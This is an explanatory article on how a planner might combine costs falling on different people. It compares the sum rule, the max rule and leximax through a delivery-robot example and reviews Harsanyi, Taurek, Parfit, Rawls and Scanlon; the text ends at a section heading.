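# Sum or maximum: how a planner should combine costs that fall on different people

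## Costs, individuals and ways of combining them

Cost aggregation is the problem of producing a single ranking of plans from the costs that each plan imposes on different people. It arises whenever one decision-maker chooses for several people and no plan is best for all of them. A hospital scheduler may be able to shorten one patient's wait only by lengthening another's, and a council that wants a music festival has to hold it near someone's home. Most of the theory comes from welfare economics and social choice theory, which study how to use the interests of individuals to judge what is better overall.

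Under the two main rules, a planner either adds up the costs and chooses the plan with the smallest total, or chooses the plan under which the largest cost to any one person is smallest. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, credit the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who was promoting addition in 1789, with making it popular, and cite Serge-Christophe Kolm (1966) and John Rawls (1971) for the idea of attending to the least favoured person.

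The planner in this literature ranks outcomes by how well each person fares, not by counting votes. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977) describes a planner who already has a number for each person's welfare in each outcome and uses only those numbers. The reason a cost falls on someone, and whether that person agreed to it, affect the ranking only if the numbers already reflect them. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, calls this the welfarist approach.

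### A robot and five people

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a crowded building and will hold somebody up whichever way it goes. It has four plans, with these delays in minutes:

| Plan | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
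| D | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 5 |

No plan is best for everyone. Person 1 loses least under B or C, person 2 under A, persons 3 and 4 under A or D, and person 5 under A or C.

The five delays in each row form a cost vector, which lists the cost that one plan imposes on each person. In symbols, it is c = (c₁, …, cₙ), where cᵢ is the cost to person i and n is the number of people. Plan A has the cost vector (10, 0, 0, 0, 0).

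The sum rule ranks c at least as high as d exactly when c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ d₁ + … + dₙ. Economists also call this rule utilitarian, and computer scientists call it min-sum. It ranks the robot's plans, from best to worst, as A (10), D (11), C (12), B (15).

The max rule ranks c at least as high as d exactly when the largest cᵢ is no bigger than the largest dᵢ. It is also called minimax, egalitarian or Rawlsian. "Rawlsian" is loose, since Rawls meant his principle for what he called primary goods, such as basic liberties, and not for well-being. Economists were slow to recognize this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. Under the max rule, B and C tie for first place with a largest delay of 3 minutes, D follows at 5, and A comes last at 10, although A has the smallest total. D wins under neither the sum rule nor the max rule, but some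 rules between the two put it first.

B and C have the same largest delay, even though C is better for one person and worse for no one. Persons 1 to 4 wait three minutes under either option, while person 5 waits three minutes under B and not at all under C. A planner who looks only at the largest delay therefore has no reason to prefer C. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024), which applies the same ideas to rating information-access systems, has a matching example with benefits. If one system gives three users (1, 0.9, 0.1) and another gives them (1, 0.8, 0.1), the two systems tie when judged only by the worst-served user.

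Leximax is the max rule with a way of breaking such ties. It sorts each plan's costs from largest to smallest, written c↓ for plan c, and compares the largest costs, then the second-largest if those are equal, and so on. Plan c is better than plan d if c↓ₖ < d↓ₖ at the first place k where the sorted lists differ, and the plans tie only if the sorted lists are identical. The sorted lists for B and C agree in the first four places and differ in the fifth, where B has 3 and C has 0, so C is better. The full order from best to worst is C, B, D, A.

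Most of the literature uses benefits, or "utilities", where this example uses costs. The planner then maximises the sum, or the smallest benefit (maximin), or the smallest benefit with ties broken by the next smallest (leximin), which *Fairly Wired* (2025) applies to dividing electricity. Treating each cost as a negative benefit preserves the rankings but not the ratios. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2025), in *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores*, imagine a best outcome that satisfies everyone in 95 of 100 periods and an alternative that satisfies everyone in 50. The alternative is roughly half as good when measured in benefits but ten times as bad when measured in costs, because it has 50 bad periods instead of 5. The term "leximax" also differs between papers. In the 1977 paper by d'Aspremont and Gevers, it is a rule about benefits that gives priority to the best-off person,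 which is the opposite of leximax here.

### Properties of a ranking

Economists compare rules by the general properties of their rankings. Four of these properties matter most for the choice between adding costs and taking their maximum.

Anonymity requires that the ranking not depend on which person bears which cost. If d contains the same costs as c in a different order, the two plans tie. The robot example shows why this requirement needs stating. A planner who cared only about person 1 would rank plans B and C first, then D, then A. The max rule gives the same order, because in every plan person 1 has the largest delay or ties for the largest. But if the ten minutes in plan A move from person 1 to person 3, the planner who cares only about person 1 ranks A first, while the max rule still ranks it last.

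Strong Pareto requires that one plan rank above another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. In symbols, if cᵢ ≤ dᵢ for every i and cⱼ < dⱼ for some j, then c is strictly better than d. Among the robot's plans, it applies only to C and B. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) also gives a weaker version, which applies only when everyone gains.

Separability requires that people whose costs are the same in two plans not affect how those plans rank. Let M be a group whose members each have cᵢ = dᵢ. If each member's cost changes to any new value that is the same in both plans, the plans' ranking must not change.

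The transfer principle, which economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle, concerns moving cost from a worse-off person to a better-off one. If cᵢ > cⱼ and t > 0 is small enough that cᵢ − t ≥ cⱼ + t, then replacing cᵢ by cᵢ − t and cⱼ by cⱼ + t must not make the plan worse. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, describes the transfer as non-leaky (one person gains exactly what the other loses) and non-rank-switching, with everyone else's holdings fixed. Some versions are stricter. For instance, *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) requires such a transfer to make things strictly better. This difference matters for both the sum and the maximum.

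| Property | Sum rule | Max rule | Leximax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Yes: a total does not depend on the order of its terms | Yes: nor does a largest entry | Yes: sorting removes the names |
| Strong Pareto | Yes: lowering any one cost lowers the total | No: B and C tie | Yes: lowering one cost lowers some place in the sorted list and raises none |
| Separability | Yes: a common cost adds the same amount to both totals | No: C beats D, but they tie if person 2 waits 9 minutes in both | Yes: a common cost enters both sorted lists and leaves the same plan ahead |
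| Transfer principle | Yes: the total stays the same | Yes: neither person ends up above the worse-off one's old cost | Yes: see the strict version |
| Strict transfer principle | No: (10,0,0,0,0) and (5,5,0,0,0) tie | No: (10,4,0,0,0) and (10,2,2,0,0) tie | Yes: the pair's higher cost falls, and the cost that rises stays below its old level |

The sum rule passes the transfer test only because it ranks the outcomes before and after the transfer equally. Endriss calls it "blind" to transfers of this kind, and a planner who uses it has no reason to make one.

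The max rule violates strong Pareto but satisfies the weak version, because if every delay falls, the largest delay falls too. Call a plan wasteful if another available plan is better for someone and worse for no one. Switching to that other plan never raises the largest delay, so in any finite set of plans at least one of the max rule's winners is not wasteful. A planner could therefore apply the max rule and then discard any wasteful winners, which would lead them to choose C over B. This patched rule still falls short of leximax. C and a new plan, (3,0,0,0,1), have the same largest delay of 3 minutes, and strong Pareto doesn't rank them because person 5 waits a minute longer under the new plan. Of these rules, only leximax picks the new plan, which saves persons 2, 3 and 4 three minutes each.

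Separability is the property most open to dispute. d'Aspremont and Gevers thought it unreasonable for people with nothing at stake in a choice to sway it, and the table's counterexample supports this. Person 2 waits nine minutes whatever the robot does, so the max rule treats three minutes and five minutes for person 1 as equally good. But Endriss warns that the condition is stronger than it first seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a view that has to reject it, on which inequality is bad as a relation between people. On that view, how bad it is for person 1 to lose five minutes depends partly on what everyone else loses, including those whose losses are fixed, so separability does not count in favour of the sum rule or leximax.

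Leximax has every property in the table, and few other rankings come close to having them all. Sakamoto (2024), in *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism*, recalls a theorem of Deschamps and Gevers about a planner who can compare both levels and differences of benefit between people. In terms of costs, if that planner's ranking satisfies the Pareto condition, anonymity and separability, it either follows the sum rule whenever two totals differ, or is leximax, or is leximax upside down, comparing the smallest costs first. The upside-down rule violates the transfer principle, since it ranks (5,5,0,0,0) below (10,0,0,0,0). A planner of this kind who accepts all four properties must therefore choose between adding costs and putting the worst-off first, and any rule between the two violates at least one of the theorem's conditions.

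Leximax has a practical drawback that the two basic rules lack. Planning software usually minimises a single number, and leximax cannot always be expressed as one. *Social Welfare Orderings* (Endriss, 2008) gives a proof, after the economist Hervé Moulin, that no function can score every vector so that the scores reproduce the leximin order, and the same holds for leximax. The proof relies on quantities that vary continuously. If delays are in whole minutes and have a known upper limit, a suitable score does exist. It weights the largest delay far more than the second-largest, the second-largest far more than the third, and so on. Weights of 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 are steep enough for the robot's four plans. They give C a score of 33,330, B 33,333, D 53,300 and A 100,000, so the planner chooses C, which has the lowest score.

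### What "fair to individuals" may mean

Defenders of adding and defenders of the maximum both call their rule fair, but we can't choose between the rules on grounds of impartiality, because both are anonymous. A planner who chooses A under the sum rule isn't singling out person 1, since the total and the choice would be the same if the ten minutes had fallen on person 4.

Fairness may instead mean giving each person's cost equal weight, so that a lost minute counts the same whoever loses it and however many minutes that person has already lost. The sum rule is fair in this sense, but the max rule is not, even though it is anonymous. Under the max rule, the delays of persons 2 to 5 in plan A could each rise from zero to ten minutes and the plan would rank no lower.

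Giving everyone's costs equal weight can still produce very lopsided results. Elkind and colleagues consider residents who object to one or the other of two local projects, with a slight majority always objecting to the same one. Suppose that every month for ten months, the same three residents object to project 2 and the other two object to project 1. If every objection counts equally, choosing project 1 each month gives the smallest total, 20, but two residents have ten bad months each and the other three have none. Alternating the projects would give everyone five bad months, for a total of 25.

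Someone who finds that unfair may want to protect the person who bears the most. The max rule and leximax do so without limit. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, critics object that both rules give even the slightest gain to the worst-off person absolute priority over large losses to everyone else. For example, both rules rank B above a plan with delays (4,0,0,0,0), so four people wait three minutes each to spare one person a single minute.

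A planner could instead require equal shares. Of the robot's plans, only B gives everyone the same delay. Endriss's Equality Principle says that society should choose an outcome with equal utility for all, and he shows that this can conflict with Pareto efficiency. In his example, Ann and Bob divide a piano, a vase, a carpet and a lawn-mower. Ann wants only the piano, worth 10 to her, and Bob gets 5 from each item he receives. They both get 10 if Ann takes the piano and one other item. Giving that other item to Bob would raise his utility to 15 without making Ann worse off, but the Equality Principle rules this out. It also favours B over C, even though B makes person 5 wait three minutes and this benefits nobody.

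The max rule, though labelled "egalitarian", accepts any inequality that does not raise the largest cost. The vector (3,0,0,0,0) ties with B under the max rule and beats it under leximax. The max rule can even favour the more unequal of two outcomes. Endriss compares benefits of (2,4), where the gap between the two people is 2, with benefits of (8,3), where it is 5. A planner who attends to the worst-off chooses (8,3), because 3 is more than 2. d'Aspremont and Gevers observe that more extreme egalitarian principles would reduce one person's benefit merely to narrow the gaps, which maximin and leximin never recommend. The plain max rule gives only a weak assurance of this, since B still ties with C. The max rule does lead to equal shares when cost can move freely between people. If the robot could spread ten minutes of delay at will, each person would be delayed by two minutes, but none of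 its four plans allows that.

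## The case for minimising the sum

The sum rule gives a lost minute the same weight whoever loses it, so two people losing three minutes each is twice as bad as one person losing three. A planner who picks plan B over plan A because B spreads the waiting more evenly makes people wait five minutes longer in total.

Defenders of the rule can also appeal to each person's own interest. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would expect to wait 2 minutes under A, 2.2 under D, 2.4 under C and 3 under B, which is how the sum rule ranks the plans. Similarly, if the robot follows plan A on five crossings and the ten-minute delay falls on a different person each time, everyone waits ten minutes in total, compared with fifteen under plan B.

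But giving everyone equal weight does not by itself require a planner to minimise the total delay. A planner could square each delay before adding and still treat all five people alike. The squared delays total 36 for C, 43 for D, 45 for B and 100 for A, so plan A drops from first place to last. Defenders of the sum rule therefore need a reason to add costs as they are, and for a long time they offered none. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham told his readers to sum but never tried to justify summing in particular. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) write in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument in 1955.

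### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's argument concerns prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An even chance of waiting ten minutes or not at all is a prospect. Harsanyi wrote about what individuals and society prefer, while Greaves, like Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, writes about what is better for each person and better overall. In those terms, the theorem has three premises:

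1. What is better for each person follows expected utility theory. This means that each outcome has a number, and the better of two prospects is the one with the better average, where more probable outcomes count for more in the average.
2. What is better overall also follows expected utility theory, with numbers of its own.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto condition applied before chance resolves, or ex ante.

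Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the rule of minimising the sum with an example about dividing fruit between two people, and the same steps work for delays. Suppose there are two people, 1 and 2, and neither ever waits more than ten minutes.

A planner can measure each person's costs with gambles. Not waiting has a cost of 0, and waiting ten minutes has a cost of 1. If person 1 finds a sure three-minute delay exactly as bad as a gamble with a probability *a* of waiting ten minutes and otherwise not waiting, then her cost of a three-minute delay is *a*. Person 2's cost of a five-minute delay, measured in the same way, is *b*. The overall cost is 0 when neither person waits, 1 when both wait ten minutes, *w* when only person 1 waits ten minutes, and *v* when only person 2 does.

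Now compare two coin tosses. In the linked toss, person 1 waits three minutes and person 2 waits five if the coin lands heads, and nobody waits if it lands tails. In the split toss, heads makes only person 1 wait, for three minutes, and tails makes only person 2 wait, for five. Either way, person 1 has an even chance of a three-minute delay and person 2 has an even chance of a five-minute delay. Neither toss is better for anyone, so by the Pareto premise they are equally good overall, and their expected overall costs must match:

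½ cost(3, 5) + ½ cost(0, 0) = ½ cost(3, 0) + ½ cost(0, 5)

Since cost(0, 0) is zero, cost(3, 5) = cost(3, 0) + cost(0, 5).

It remains to find the overall cost when only one person waits. For person 1, a three-minute delay is as bad as a probability *a* of ten minutes. Person 2 waits in neither case, so the Pareto premise makes these two prospects equally bad overall, and cost(3, 0) must equal *a* times *w*. By the same reasoning cost(0, 5) equals *b* times *v*, which gives

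cost(3, 5) = *wa* + *vb*.

For n people, the overall cost is w₁u₁(c₁) + … + wₙuₙ(cₙ), where uᵢ(cᵢ) is person i's cost as measured by gambles and every weight wᵢ is positive.

The argument starts adding costs across people at the step with the two coin tosses, so an opponent of adding has most reason to object there. The linked toss makes both people wait or neither, while the split toss always makes exactly one wait. A planner who minimised the expected largest delay would prefer the linked toss, because its expected largest delay is 2.5 minutes, compared with 4 for the split toss. Greaves accepts that anyone who values equality between people for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto premise for prospects. Others, including the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, have doubted that the overall ranking should follow expected utility theory.

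The theorem allows unequal weights, such as *w* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.1, so Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, describes Harsanyi's results as axiomatizations of "weighted utilitarian" rules. Equal weights require a further assumption, anonymity applied to levels of well-being, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the Principle of Impartiality. If equal delays leave persons 1 and 2 equally badly off, this principle implies that a ten-minute delay for person 1 alone is as bad overall as a ten-minute delay for person 2 alone. Therefore *w* equals *v*, and each is one half.

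This assumption relies on comparisons between people's levels of well-being, which are not among the theorem's premises. Also, if the principle holds for every length of delay, then persons 1 and 2 must have the same cost, as measured by gambles, for each length. Everyone must therefore have the same attitude to risk, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk themselves find incredible.

### What the theorem's numbers measure

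With equal weights, Harsanyi's planner minimises u(c₁) + … + u(cₙ), with the same function u for everyone, whereas the sum rule minimises c₁ + … + cₙ. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem does not justify moving from the first sum to the second, because u describes how people should rank gambles and need not measure how badly off anyone is.

Suppose that a ten-minute delay is twice as bad for anyone as a five-minute one, and that people are cautious, so that a certain delay of seven minutes is better for each of them than an even chance of ten minutes or none. Squaring the delays fits this attitude, since 49 is less than half of 100. A planner who adds the squares then satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises and the Principle of Impartiality, yet ranks plan A last. So the theorem that supports adding costs can also support a rule that gives priority to people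 with larger costs, if risk-aversion is the right attitude for each person to take.

Harsanyi never fully answered this objection. Sen wrote that "there is no obligation to talk about V-values only", meaning the numbers that come from gambles. Harsanyi replied that Sen would still add those numbers when choosing policies and would only refuse to call them welfare, which he called an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves agrees that Harsanyi had missed the point but thinks he was right not to be moved by it. She argues that before the 1940s the word "well-being" probably had no settled meaning when people used it to say how much better one life was than another. She compares this to people moving cubic packages. They can all agree on which package is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. In her view, Harsanyi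 was free to choose the measure that comes from gambles, much as physicists after Einstein had to decide which of two quantities to call "mass".

This reply saves Harsanyi's claim to have defended utilitarianism, but it is less help to a planner who measures delays in minutes. On Greaves's view, the planner may define each person's cost in terms of gambles and then add the costs. If people are cautious about delays, these costs rise faster than the minutes, and the total may favour plan C over plan A. The theorem supports adding minutes only if it is right to be risk-neutral about them, so that a certain five-minute delay is exactly as bad as an even chance of a ten-minute delay or none.

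Some defenders argue for risk-neutrality directly by appealing to Bernoulli's Hypothesis, on which one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as great. That would make u a straight line in well-being and complete the argument for the sum rule. The philosopher John Broome finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight, because it would make an even chance of doubling or losing all one's well-being just as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence: if everyone must share one attitude to risk, neutrality is the symmetrical choice. This support is weak because it depends on requiring everyone to share one attitude, which they call incredible.

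Sen's objection also requires a way to measure well-being without gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider several. Asking how many people in one state would balance one person in another already involves adding across people, and asking how many years in a middling state are worth one good year involves adding across time. A method that assumes less is to compare changes directly, by asking whether going from no delay to five minutes is as bad as going from five minutes to ten. If people can make such judgments reliably, Sen has his independent measure, and it becomes meaningful to ask whether u is a straight line.

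A planner who distrusts gambles altogether can still justify adding costs, using an argument that the economist Marcus Fleming found in 1952 and Harsanyi endorsed. It needs at least three people and relies on separability. The planner takes a small delay for person 1 as the unit, then divides the possible delays for persons 2 and 3 into steps that are each exactly as bad overall as that unit. Separability ensures that a step for person 2 stays the same size however long person 3 waits. The steps for different people are therefore interchangeable, and the worse of two plans is the one with more steps in total.

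Leximax also satisfies separability, but this argument does not rule it out because the proof also assumes continuity, which means roughly that tiny changes in a plan cannot make its ranking jump. Leximax violates continuity. It ranks (3,0,0,0,0) above plan B, but if person 1 waits even one second longer, it ranks her plan below B. For someone who accepts continuity, the steps add up, but they need not all last the same number of minutes, since the tenth minute of a delay may contain more steps than the first. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the question is "not whether to add up, but what to add up".

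### Whether the numbers should count

Harsanyi assumes that outcomes can be better or worse overall, not only for particular people. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, challenged that assumption using a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Six people will die without a drug. One of them needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people think the drug should go to the five. Taurek denied that anyone without special obligations has to give it to them, and said that he would flip a coin to give all six an even chance. He would do the same for fifty people against one.

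Taurek begins with what David may do. If David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anybody. If someone told him that five deaths would be worse than one, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" It is worse for each of the five if they die, and worse for David if he does. Taurek then argues that if David may save himself, someone else who owns the drug may take David's side and save him too, so there is no general duty to save the five.

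The argument also depends on the view that when several people die, nobody suffers their combined loss. None of the five would lose more than David would, and the loss to any one of them is no greater because the other four die as well. "Suffering is not additive in this way," Taurek writes, since many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's having a migraine. He would save five objects from a fire rather than one equally valuable object, because the five together are worth five times as much to him. But a person's loss matters to him because of what it means to that person.

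In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replied to each step. David may save his own life rather than five others, but this doesn't give a stranger permission to save David instead of the five. Most people think that someone may keep their own arm rather than save a stranger's life. It doesn't follow that a bystander who would lose nothing either way may save the arm instead of the life.

Parfit argues that someone might reasonably judge fifty minor headaches in their own life worse than one migraine, because the headaches would involve more suffering in total. Taurek accepts such totals within one life, and Parfit thinks they mean the same thing when the fifty headaches belong to fifty people. Together, the lesser pains can be as bad as one great pain without anyone feeling them as one. If a sum of suffering had to be felt by one person to be real, Parfit asks, why not also require that it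 be felt at one moment? The worst possible suffering might then be so brief that nobody minded it. He also argues that saving the five shows equal concern for everyone: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He grants that a coin toss has some value, since it gives David a chance, but he thinks the five lives outweigh that value.

Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that this last step does not follow. Taurek and Parfit each claimed that only his own view treats people as equals, and Muñoz tests these claims by comparing their views with two voting rules. When everyone has the same amount at stake, Parfit's view is like majority rule, under which the option that more people prefer wins. Taurek's view is like unanimity rule, under which one option beats another only if everybody prefers it. David prefers the option that saves him and the five prefer the option that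 saves them, so neither option wins and the rescuer may choose either.

Majority rule and unanimity rule both satisfy anonymity, since swapping who holds which preference never changes the result. Only majority rule satisfies responsiveness, which requires that one person's change of mind be enough to break a tie. Suppose a rescue mission can save either David in the north or Elise and fifty others in the south. Under unanimity rule the two options tie, and they still tie if Elise moves north to join David.

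The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that equal treatment requires responsiveness, because a preference that never makes a difference has not really counted. Muñoz disagrees. A two-thirds majority rule also leaves some ties unbroken when one voter switches, but few would say that it treats voters unequally. Unanimity rule even gives each person a power that majority rule does not, the power to turn a defeat into a tie. Muñoz concludes that equality requires only anonymity. Majority rule and unanimity rule are equally anonymous, so "each counts for one" does not show whether more count for more. He conjectures that no convincing argument from neutral premises will settle whether numbers count.

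Kamm's own argument for saving more people shows how hard it is to justify that choice without combining people's claims. She compares one person's claim with that of one member of the larger group, finds them equal, and lets the claim of a further member break the tie. Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, endorses the philosopher Michael Otsuka's objection that the further member's claim breaks the tie only when combined with the first member's, since the lone person's claim ties with each of theirs taken separately.

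Henning would instead give everyone affected an equal vote, out of respect for their right to a say in the decision. If they all vote to save themselves, the larger group wins. This may be a good reason to count people, but it doesn't justify adding up their minutes. Four of the robot's five people would vote for plan A over plan B, even if person 1 had to wait an hour. Henning also thinks that numbers matter only when the harms are close in size.

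A planner who must rank every plan has less freedom than Taurek's rescuer. Let a death cost 1, and list the costs to Al, Bob and Cait in that order. Saving Bob and Cait costs (1,0,0), saving only Bob costs (1,0,1), and saving only Al costs (0,1,1). Strong Pareto makes (1,0,0) better than (1,0,1), and anonymity, as economists apply it to cost vectors, makes (1,0,1) tie with (0,1,1). In a complete and consistent ranking, saving two people must then be better than saving one. Kamm gives the same argument in words. Muñoz replies on Taurek's behalf that the tie is not a true one, because Al's death and Bob's death may be on a par, meaning that neither is worse but they are bad in different ways, so one cannot simply stand in for the other. This reply rejects the economists' anonymity, which is stronger than the voting version. A planner who accepts the economists' version, as followers of the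 sum rule and leximax do, must take the number of people saved into account.

But a rule can take numbers into account without adding up costs. Leximax, for example, also saves Bob and Cait, while the plain max rule ranks the two options equally and so comes closest to Taurek's view. Unlike leximax, the sum rule lets enough small costs outweigh a large one, and Parfit's slogan about equal weight doesn't establish that they do. In the same article, he describes a view on which numbers count when harms are equal, but we should prevent one much greater harm rather than any number of much smaller ones. He left open whether to accept this view.

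### The separateness of persons

Parfit's comparison with a single life makes a natural case for plan A. Someone who faced all five of plan B's delays herself, one a day, would wait fifteen minutes in total and would gladly swap them for a single ten-minute wait. Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarians extend the principle of choice for one person to a whole society, as if its members were a single person. The woman who makes the swap gets back the time she gives up, but under plan A person 1 waits ten minutes and gets nothing back, because the time saved goes to the other four people.

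If the complaint is that person 1 gets no compensation, it also applies to plan B. Under B, persons 2 to 5 each wait three minutes longer than under A, entirely for person 1's sake, and nobody compensates them either. Any rule that ever accepts a cost to one person for the benefit of another has this feature, and so does taxing high earners to help people in need. A planner could avoid it only by giving everyone a veto, which in the robot's case would rule out choosing either plan over the other.

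Another version of the objection is that adding treats people as containers for welfare, so that it doesn't matter who has it as long as the total is the same. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell illustrates the worry with someone who judges outcomes by total welfare and has enough antidote to save only one of two poisoned people. Knowing that the total will be the same whomever she saves, she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. She is wrong to feel this way, and critics blame her theory for it.

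Chappell replies that the theory need not imply this. A utilitarian can hold that each person's welfare is a separate good, valuable for its own sake, and that these goods weigh equally. It is then right to feel torn between the two victims and, for the sake of the one who dies, to regret the death. Separate goods can still be traded for one another. An art collector may value every painting she owns for itself and yet use one to smother a fire that would destroy five others. She makes a real sacrifice, and may be right to do so. In the same way, a planner who chooses plan A can regard person 1's ten minutes as a loss that the others' gains outweigh but do not cancel.

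This answers the charge that adding must overlook the differences between people, but it does not show that someone who takes those differences seriously should add. Muñoz's defence of Taurek starts from much the same thought, that losses to different people are different losses, and concludes that they cannot be exchanged one for one. Chappell needs the further claim that distinct goods are equally weighty, which Muñoz denies. Even someone who accepts that claim may object to weighing one person's loss against the total of other people's losses. Person 1 loses seven more minutes under plan A than under plan B, while the other four people together lose twelve fewer. A planner who adds compares seven with twelve, but none of the four would lose more than three extra minutes under plan B, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that person 1's complaint should be compared with theirs one at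 a time.

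## The case for minimising the largest individual cost

If we compare people's complaints individually, plan B is better than plan A, and it is also the choice under the max rule. The rule's best-known philosophical support comes from Rawls and Scanlon, although neither proposed it as a formula for choosing delivery routes.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Rawls asks which principles people would agree on for the basic institutions of their society if they did not know their own social position, wealth or talents. He calls this imagined situation the original position, and the people in it choose behind a veil of ignorance. They care only about their own interests and those of their descendants, but behind the veil they cannot tailor the principles to suit themselves.

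Anyone behind the veil of ignorance might turn out to be the worst-off member of society. Rawls argues that people there would use the maximin rule, which ranks arrangements by the worst position in each. They would therefore adopt his difference principle, under which one set of institutions is better than another if its worst-off members fare better.

The equal-chance argument for the sum rule uses almost the same thought experiment. Before Rawls, Harsanyi had imagined people choosing without knowing their positions, and *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi 1975) explains where he and Rawls disagree. Rawls accepts that if people behind the veil use probabilities, they should treat every position as equally likely. But he objects to using probabilities without evidence, and people behind the veil have no evidence about which positions they will hold. He also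 thinks a choice based on maximin is easier to justify to other people, including one's descendants.

Harsanyi replies that people's choices imply probabilities even when they decline to state any. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins the next election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever you choose, you act as if that result is at least as likely as the other. A person who follows maximin acts as if the worst result were nearly certain, which can be absurd. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin favours the dull job, however small the risk. He also thinks that all descendants except the worst-off could complain about an ancestor who gave the worst-off undue priority.

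The flight example is a good reason not to use maximin for everyday risks. It is less clear that it defeats Rawls, because the New Yorker who takes the risk would also enjoy the job, whereas in a society one person may bear the loss while others enjoy the gain. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the disagreement is about moral ideals as well as decision theory. On his account, Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonality. If he is right, the veil provides little neutral reason for putting the worst-off first, since the choice of how to set it up already reflects a moral view.

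A planner who cites Rawls in support of the max rule also applies Rawls's argument beyond its intended scope in two ways. The difference principle concerns basic institutions rather than single decisions, and it compares people's shares of primary goods rather than their delays. Rawls wrote in 1974 that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle" and that he did not mean it for questions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Planners therefore need a separate argument for the max rule.

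### Justifying a choice to each person

Scanlon's theory, contractualism, is closer to what a planner needs because it covers individual actions as well as institutions. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an action is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The grounds for rejecting a principle must be personal, meaning they concern how it would affect the objector's own life. Several people with small burdens cannot object that their burdens add up to a large total, because none of them bears the total.

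Scanlon first understood the test as comparing one person's objection with the strongest objection of any single person on the other side. The planner then looks for the plan whose strongest individual objection is weakest.

His best-known example takes place in the transmitter room of a television station. Electrical equipment has fallen on a technician named Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, his colleagues would have to take the station off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has a large audience and an hour left. Waiting until the match ends would not make his injury worse. Should they rescue him now?

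Suppose the extra pain of waiting has a cost of 10,000 units for Jones, and missing fifteen minutes of the match has a cost of one unit for each viewer. The cost vector is (10,000, 0, 0, …) for waiting and (0, 1, 1, …) for an immediate rescue. Under the sum rule, the planner leaves Jones where he is once more than 10,000 people are watching. If his pain were assigned a higher cost, a large enough audience would still outweigh it. Under the max rule, the planner compares 10,000 with 1 and frees him at once, however many people are watching. Scanlon's test gives the same result, since no viewer can claim that a quarter of an hour of football matters more than an hour of agony.

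Many philosophers find this verdict obvious, but Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the case and doubts that it succeeds as an appeal to commonly held convictions.

Scanlon's test and the max rule give the same answer in Jones's case, but they measure different things. The max rule ranks plans by the largest burden that any one person bears. A person's complaint against a plan, on the simplest reading, depends on how much more they bear under that plan than under the alternative. Suppose two people's delays, in minutes, are (10, 0) under one plan and (9, 8) under another. The max rule ranks the second plan higher because its longest delay is nine minutes rather than ten. But person 1 is delayed only one minute more under the first plan than under the second, while person 2 is delayed eight minutes more under the second than under the first, so a planner who compares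 complaints chooses the first.

Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, is inclined to agree with Parfit that relief may matter more for someone who would otherwise be worse off. Giving that relief more weight brings summing costs closer to minimising the largest individual cost, but the two approaches fully agree only if one minute of relief for the person with the longer delay always outweighs any number of minutes for someone with a shorter delay.

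Contractualism also tests principles rather than isolated actions, which changes what people can complain about. Parfit imagined that Grey could give White one of his organs, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years but give White many more. If we compare only those two burdens, White's is greater and Grey must give up the organ. Scanlon answers that everyone has reason to want secure possession of their organs. Under a principle requiring such transfers, White himself could keep the new organ only until someone else would benefit from it more.

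The robot's planner can apply the same reasoning to repeated crossings. If plan A's ten-minute delay falls on a different person each time, everyone waits less in total over five crossings than under plan B, so nobody has much reason to reject the policy. If the delay always falls on person 1, she has a strong complaint. A contractualist would want to know which policy the robot follows before condemning plan A.

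### From two people to leximax

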